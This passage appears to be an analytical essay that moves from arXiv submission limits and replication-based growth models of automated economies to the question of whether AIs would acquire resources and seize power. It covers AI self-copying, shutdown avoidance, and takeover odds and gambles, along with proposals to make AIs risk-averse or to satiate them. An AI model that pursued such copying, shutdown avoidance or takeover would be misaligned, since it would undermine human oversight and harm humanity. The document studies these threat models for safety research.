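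Large collaborations can also get around the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, as telescoper (2026) points out on the astronomy blog *In the Dark*. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), the site received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September but only about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. One month of data cannot show how many papers there would have been without the limit.

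Critics of the limit regard the shortage of moderators as a choice. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets "human bandwidth" determine how much science enters the record each month, even though science has sped up. On this view, arXiv should change how it checks papers instead of rationing moderators' time. The number of volunteer moderators might then no longer limit how many papers arXiv could accept, though readers would still have limited time to read them.

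### Copying the suppliers

An owner who cannot buy another 1,000 chips could copy the factory that makes them. The new factory would need its own machines, so the owner could copy the firms that build those, and then the power plants, steelworks and mines that supply them all. Each step moves an input from Z to X.

If every input is something the enlarged operation can produce for itself, constant returns to scale lead to exponential growth.

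1. Let K be the total amount of these inputs, in fixed proportions to each other. Constant returns mean that output is aK, where a is a fixed number.
2. The owner reinvests a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the existing inputs wears out each year. K therefore grows by (sa − δ) × K a year.
3. The growth rate, sa − δ, does not depend on K. A large operation takes as long to double as a small one did.

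A single input that cannot grow makes growth slow down over time. Suppose one operation can copy all its inputs and doubles every year. Another starts at the same growth rate, but its output follows the formula with exponents of 0.8 on K and 0.2 on Z, and Z is fixed. Ignoring wear, its growth rate falls in proportion to K^−0.2. After ten years, the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second about 77-fold. After 20 years, the first has grown more than a million-fold and the second about 760-fold.

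Human labor is the most important input that firms have never been able to manufacture. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with constant returns to scale in which AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work, but only if bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more valuable. As computing power increases, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work.

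In the simplest case, where every kind of work is a bottleneck, output becomes A × (Q + H). Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do all the human workers' work, and A is a constant. If Q and H are both 100, doubling Q raises output by only 50%. If Q is 10,000 and H is still 100, doubling Q raises output by 99%. The number of people is fixed in both cases, but it no longer limits output because computing power can replace them in any task.

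Restrepo's result depends on growth in computing power, which he takes as given. Where physical work is needed, he treats Q as a bundle of computing power and energy. How quickly an economy could build more of everything is a separate question that depends on factories, machines and materials.

### How fast an automated economy could double

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays from 2026, estimates this speed from government records of what each industry buys. The first essay assumes that robots and AI have replaced all human labor but that production methods are otherwise unchanged. It then finds the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate.

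Suppose an economy makes only one product, and that producing a dollar's worth of it a year requires 75 cents' worth of equipment, uses up 50 cents' worth of materials and wears out 5 cents' worth of the equipment. The remaining 45 cents can pay for new equipment. Since 45 is 60% of 75, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year, which doubles it in a little under 14 months.

The full calculation does the same for 398 American industries at once, using records of their materials, equipment, buildings and depreciation. It finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest while each supplies the others with exactly what they need. Machinery makes up 17% of that mix, compared with 1% of today's economy, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%.

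Replacing workers is cheap in this calculation. A robot body costs $30,000 and does roughly $260,000 worth of work a year, and a $425,000 share of a data center replaces about 130 workers. Having to build robots and data centers therefore slows growth only a little. The other complications together slow it more, which is visible in the doubling times.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Doubling time with today's operating hours | With all plants staffed around the clock | With no downtime at all |
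|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| The economy has to build the robots and data centers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

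An automated economy would probably fall between the last two columns, so it would double in about a year if none of its output were consumed. Similar calculations for other industrial countries give comparable rates. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, the economy would double in about 1.5 years with round-the-clock staffing, before allowing for the lower rows of the table.

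The calculation assumes constant returns instead of testing them. Apart from adjustments for mining and energy, each industry uses the same inputs per unit of output at any size. The essay therefore applies the replication argument to 398 industries and calculates how quickly all of them could be copied together. Growth would be faster if an industry became more efficient with size, and slower if one were limited by a shared input that the calculation leaves out.

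Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion from a much simpler model with constant returns, no technological progress and only two inputs, capital and workers, where workers can be people or AI systems. In this model, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of building an AI worker is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimated the cost at $15,000, so growth above 30% would require a savings rate of about 20%, which is within the historical range for Western countries.

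That estimate depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save everything it produced to reach 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu took their computing figure from a study whose plausible range, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covers four orders of magnitude.

### Chips that make chips

In a model by Epoch AI, growth is faster than exponential because the economy's AI improves as the economy grows. Computer chips are the only capital good, and AI systems use them to make more chips. Part of the stock trains AI and the rest runs it. With K for the number of chips, T for the training compute accumulated so far and q for the share of chips used in training, the model is

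dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

The first equation uses Epoch AI's earlier result that output is proportional to serving compute times T^c. In the model, chips never wear out, the economy reinvests everything, and prices stay stable. In Epoch AI's example, c is 1, half of the chips are used for training, and K and T both start at 1. The table compares the solution for this example with an economy that starts in the same position but never improves its AI.

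| Time | Chips if the AI never improves | Chips if training improves the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | About 400 |

The middle column grows exponentially. In the last column the growth rate keeps rising, and the equations give an infinite number of chips at time 3.14, which no real economy could produce. Once extra training stops helping with a given task, growth is at most exponential.

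The model also does not list every input. A chip factory needs machines, water, chemicals and electricity, and a finished chip needs a building and a power supply. Because chips are the model's only capital good, it shows what could happen if the supply of everything else grew as fast as needed, but not whether any of these inputs would limit growth.

### Inputs that accumulate slowly

Today's economy would need time to reach the fast-growing mix of industries, because it produces too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. The second essay of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that total output would take about five years to double if 13% of output went into building the automated economy, and about 12 years if only 0.1% did. The automated economy grows exponentially, so investing 130 times less sets it back by only about seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling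 a year.

Most factories also take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. With round-the-clock staffing, a two-year delay before new buildings come into use would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, even if equipment arrived immediately. The economy would still double in about 17 months. Delay alone does not stop exponential growth, because each finished factory produces output while the next one is being built.

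Energy is a greater difficulty. By the first essay's estimates, there is too little recoverable oil to build an economy five times the present size with current technology. With fossil fuels and round-the-clock staffing, the growth rate is 0.79 a year. It would fall to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with only solar power and four hours of battery storage at the costs projected for 2030. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power. More storage would require more capital and slow growth further.

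Land can't accumulate at all, but an economy can come to depend on it less. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses recent research by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who attribute much of Britain's rapid growth in the Industrial Revolution to a declining dependence on land. In the formula with a shared input, this corresponds to a smaller exponent on Z. If that exponent fell from 0.2 to 0.1, doubling X would multiply output by 1.87 instead of 1.74. An owner may therefore be able to depend less on a fixed input by redesigning production.

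Permission may be the hardest input to get around, because governments can refuse to let automated industries expand no matter how many robots are available. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting cooperation between countries that would each have strong reasons to go ahead with automation. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They also complain that many people who object that inputs are scarce never say how much growth the scarcity would still allow.

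The input-output calculation addresses that complaint for several materials, and the results depend on how far growth has gone. In an economy ten times the present size, iron would still be plentiful but copper would not, because total extraction would exceed 5 billion tonnes, and known and undiscovered resources are estimated at 5 to 6 billion. Aluminum could replace much of the copper, with some penalty in size and weight. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach ten times its present size in less than four years.

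A reader of Kimball's essay proposed "planets" as the last input one would reach by widening the boundary of what is copied. He thought that acquiring another planet might be prohibitively difficult even in the long run, the period in which a firm can change all its inputs. A copy built on this Earth has to share its copper, customers and governments with the original, whereas a second Earth would come with its own.

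## From doubled output to the chance of reaching a goal

Suppose one site gives an AI a 60% chance of reaching its goal. A second, identical site can double the number of tasks the AI finishes, but it cannot raise the chance to 120%. Output can keep growing in proportion to the number of sites, but the probability cannot exceed one, so the gain in probability from each additional site must eventually shrink toward zero, even if the copies are exact.

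Adding an identical second site lets an AI at least double its output, but it guarantees only that the AI's chance of success won't fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers an agent that gains new options while keeping all its old ones at no extra cost. The agent can ignore the new options, so the best result it can expect is no worse than before. Likewise, an AI could leave its second site idle. How much its chance of success rises depends on how much the extra output helps it reach its goal.

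### Independent attempts

Suppose the goal is to prove one particular theorem, and each copy of an AI operation finds a proof with probability 0.3. If the attempts are independent, all n copies fail with probability 0.7^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(n) = 1 − 0.7^n

| Copies | Independent attempts | With a shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
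| 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.80 |

If the attempts are independent, the second copy adds 0.21 to the chance of reaching the goal, and the eighth adds only about 0.02. It takes 13 copies to raise the chance to 0.99 and 20 to raise it to 0.999.

Returns shrink much more slowly when each copy is unlikely to succeed. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance, two copies have almost exactly twice the chance of one, and a hundred have about 95 times the chance. An AI pursuing a goal it is unlikely to reach may therefore have good reason to acquire a hundredth copy, while an AI with an easier goal would have stopped long before.

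Copies that divide the work can do better than copies that make independent attempts. Suppose a 1,000-page contract contains one mistake, and each site has time to read 300 pages and always recognizes the mistake if it reads that page. One site finds it with probability 0.3, two sites reading different pages with probability 0.6, and three with probability 0.9. Each of the first three sites adds 0.3, so returns in the probability of success are constant up to that point. The fourth site has only 100 pages left to read, so it adds 0.1, and a fifth adds nothing.

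### A shared cause of failure

Copies that run on the same weights can all fail for the same reason, just as they can all give the same wrong answer. In the table's last column, there is a probability of 0.2 that every copy fails, perhaps because the proof needs an idea that the model cannot produce. Otherwise, each copy succeeds independently with probability 0.375. A single copy still has a chance of 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, but n copies have a chance of

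P(n) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^n)

With eight copies, the AI's chance of reaching the goal is 0.78, and no number of copies can raise it above 0.8. A ninth copy would add less than 0.01. If the AI could instead halve the probability of the shared failure, for example by giving the copies a different method to fall back on, its chance with eight copies would rise to about 0.88.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects AI systems to copy themselves for protection and to spread the copies across different places, so that losing any one matters less. Distance protects the copies from a fire or a power cut, but not from a mistake in the weights they all use.

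### Contests with a rival

Some goals require an AI to do better than someone else, such as winning a customer or a lawsuit. Economists describe these situations with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning for any combination of efforts. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to a production function, but note that its output is a probability and that each side's effort reduces the other's chance. They add that effort may itself be the output of an ordinary production function with many inputs. Copying an operation can thus double an AI's effort, and the contest function determines how much this changes its chance of winning.

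In the simplest version of a formula by the economist Gordon Tullock, a side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives the general form for efforts C₁ and C₂:

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

The larger m is, the more an advantage in effort counts. The table holds the rival's effort at 1.

| AI's effort | Chance of winning, m = 1 | Chance of winning, m = 3 |
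|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

When m is 1, returns diminish from the start. When m is 3, an AI that makes half its rival's effort can multiply its chance of success by 4.5 if it matches its rival. Hirshleifer's formula for the turning point implies that each addition of effort is then worth more than the last until the AI reaches about 79% of its rival's effort, after which returns diminish.

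If both sides double their efforts, the ratio between them stays the same and so do their chances. So an AI that expects its rival to match every new site has little reason to build one, unless it thinks the rival might expand anyway.

This result depends on the ratio formula. Hirshleifer also considers contests in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts. With one of the settings he plots, efforts of 110 and 100 give the stronger side a chance of about 0.60. Doubling both efforts doubles the gap and raises that chance to 0.69. Jia and colleagues describe contests that may have no winner, such as a race for a patent. In one version, if two rivals each make an effort of 1, each has a one-third chance of winning, and otherwise neither wins. If both double their efforts, each side's chance rises to 0.4.

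The choice of formula also affects whether the sides compete at all. Under the ratio formula, they can never both spend nothing, because the smallest effort by one would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. Under the difference formula, both can spend nothing, as in one of Hirshleifer's examples, where each side values the prize at 100 and neither gains by starting to spend. In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, accepting a chance of about 0.07.

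### Thresholds

Effort can also achieve nothing until it reaches a certain level. Suppose a customer will pay only if an AI checks 2,000 contracts by midnight. One site that can check 1,000 by then has no chance of being paid. Adding a second identical site doubles output and raises the chance from zero to one, and a third site would not raise it further.

In a contest, the threshold is the rival's effort. Hirshleifer mentions a standard model of combat, Lanchester's equations, in which the larger force always wins. This model is the limit of the ratio formula as m approaches infinity. In this model, an AI slightly weaker than its rival would benefit enormously from a small addition, while one far ahead would gain nothing from it.

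A threshold can also make an AI willing to gamble. If it has half the resources it needs and no other way to get the rest, it should accept any bet that might double them, even at terrible odds, because keeping what it has would leave it with no chance of reaching its goal.

### The claim that most goals call for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted this. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost all goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* that some things, including resources, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue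 them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

To apply this to an AI that can copy its operation, one has to show four things:

1. With more resources, the AI can produce more output.
2. More output gives it a better chance of reaching its goal.
3. The improvement is worth what the resources cost.
4. The AI will therefore try to get them.

The replication argument supports only the claim that output doubles, and only if the AI obtains a complete second set of inputs. Whether more output improves the chance of success depends on the goal and on anyone who opposes it. In the examples so far, the effect of adding a second site has ranged from no improvement to certain success.

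Philosophers have tried to establish how useful resources are to an agent whose goal is unknown. In one of the definitions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says that an agent gains power when it can bring about everything it could before and more. He argues that an agent never does worse by choosing more power in this sense if it maximizes expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power can count as power in a related sense, but that this involves "quite a bit of idealization" because it assumes they help with any goal.

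He also proves that some options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. An example with ten possible outcomes illustrates this. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. If nine of the ten outcomes are good for the agent, the first option guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives a 0.92 chance of one. If only one outcome is good, the chance is 0.11 with the first option and 0.25 with the second. Extra resources may likewise be good for preventing one disaster but poor for bringing about one rare success.

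Another approach counts the options open to an agent. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that, in a certain class of environments, having more options is at least as good under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. They infer that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, which leaves them with no options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies by imagining "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favors entering it. But a sophisticated agent would presumably regard all those states as much alike, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what it will do. Similarly, a hundred more sites would give an AI many more options, but these would be worthless to it if none affected its chance of reaching its goal.

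Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance. Running extra copies can leave less to chance when the copies fail independently. According to Tarsney, however, Gallow does not think that agents in general have a reason to seek power.

### Open-ended and bounded goals

Omohundro's best-known example is a chess robot that values winning as many games as possible against good players. This goal is open-ended because more wins are always worth more. If the robot values every win equally, twice as many wins are worth twice as much, so constant returns in output become constant returns in value. However, copying the robot does not supply more good players to beat.

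A shared cause of failure also matters less if the AI's goal is simply to add up successes. Eight copies that each succeed with probability 0.3 average 2.4 successes whether or not their failures are independent, so the AI has no reason to prefer independent failures. It has a strong reason to prefer them if it needs one success, because its chance of getting at least one is 0.94 when failures are independent and 0.78 when they share a cause.

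Proving one theorem is a bounded goal, which an AI can finish. Once success is likely, more copies only make it more certain, and their cost determines how many are worth running. Suppose each copy independently has a 30% chance of finding a proof and costs 1% of what a proof is worth. The AI should run ten copies, because an eleventh would raise the chance of success by only about 0.8 percentage points. If copies became a hundred times cheaper, it should run 23. If it instead valued every success as much as the first, each copy would add an expected 30% of a proof's value at either price, and it should keep adding copies for as long as it could get them on the same terms.

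Even an AI with a bounded goal has no reason to stop using more resources if it gives up nothing to get them. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but an AI that maximizes expected utility would continue unless it had something better to do. Bostrom also expects advanced technology to make resources in space very easy to acquire, because a single self-reproducing probe could start the colonization of much of the observable universe. He accepts that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or competes with others of similar power.

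*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a further reason to expect AIs to want more. An AI with many goals will keep wanting more if even one of them can never be fully satisfied. Even if all its goals are bounded, it could use spare resources to become slightly more certain of success or to defend what it has achieved.

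The point about mixed goals is more important. Suppose an AI cares mostly about one theorem but also places a little value on every other theorem it proves. Once the first proof is nearly certain, the other theorems provide almost all of its reason to expand, and that reason does not weaken as it adds copies. A purely bounded goal gives a much weaker reason to expand. In the example with independent attempts, 23 copies leave less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of failure, so even a small drawback or risk can outweigh the benefit of another copy.

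### From a reason to an action

Thorstad separates the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. For example, he has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The claim that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is stronger still, and Thorstad argues that it needs its own evidence, such as evidence that an AI places far too little weight on the harm. Showing that more copies would help an AI is not enough to establish that claim.

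Tarsney agrees that an aversion to power could stop an agent from seeking it. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect aversion than attraction. His claim is strongest for an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt would require great sacrifices. Suppose an AI with a bounded goal already has a 95% chance of achieving it. Seizing control could add at most five percentage points, and if a failed attempt would ruin its chances, it should not try unless the attempt is more than 95% likely to work.

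An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would accept worse odds than a risk-averse one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers such an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe to get it to cooperate instead. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less, so that they would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If the AI's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, and a failed takeover left it with nothing, it would cooperate for any guaranteed share above a quarter.

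In a related proposal, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended but modest preferences, provided that the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously and that satisfying them neither makes it much less useful nor risks making it more ambitious. Such offers can still fail if the AI's goal is bounded but has a high threshold. For example, an AI that needs half the universe to achieve anything would turn down a quarter and take the gamble.
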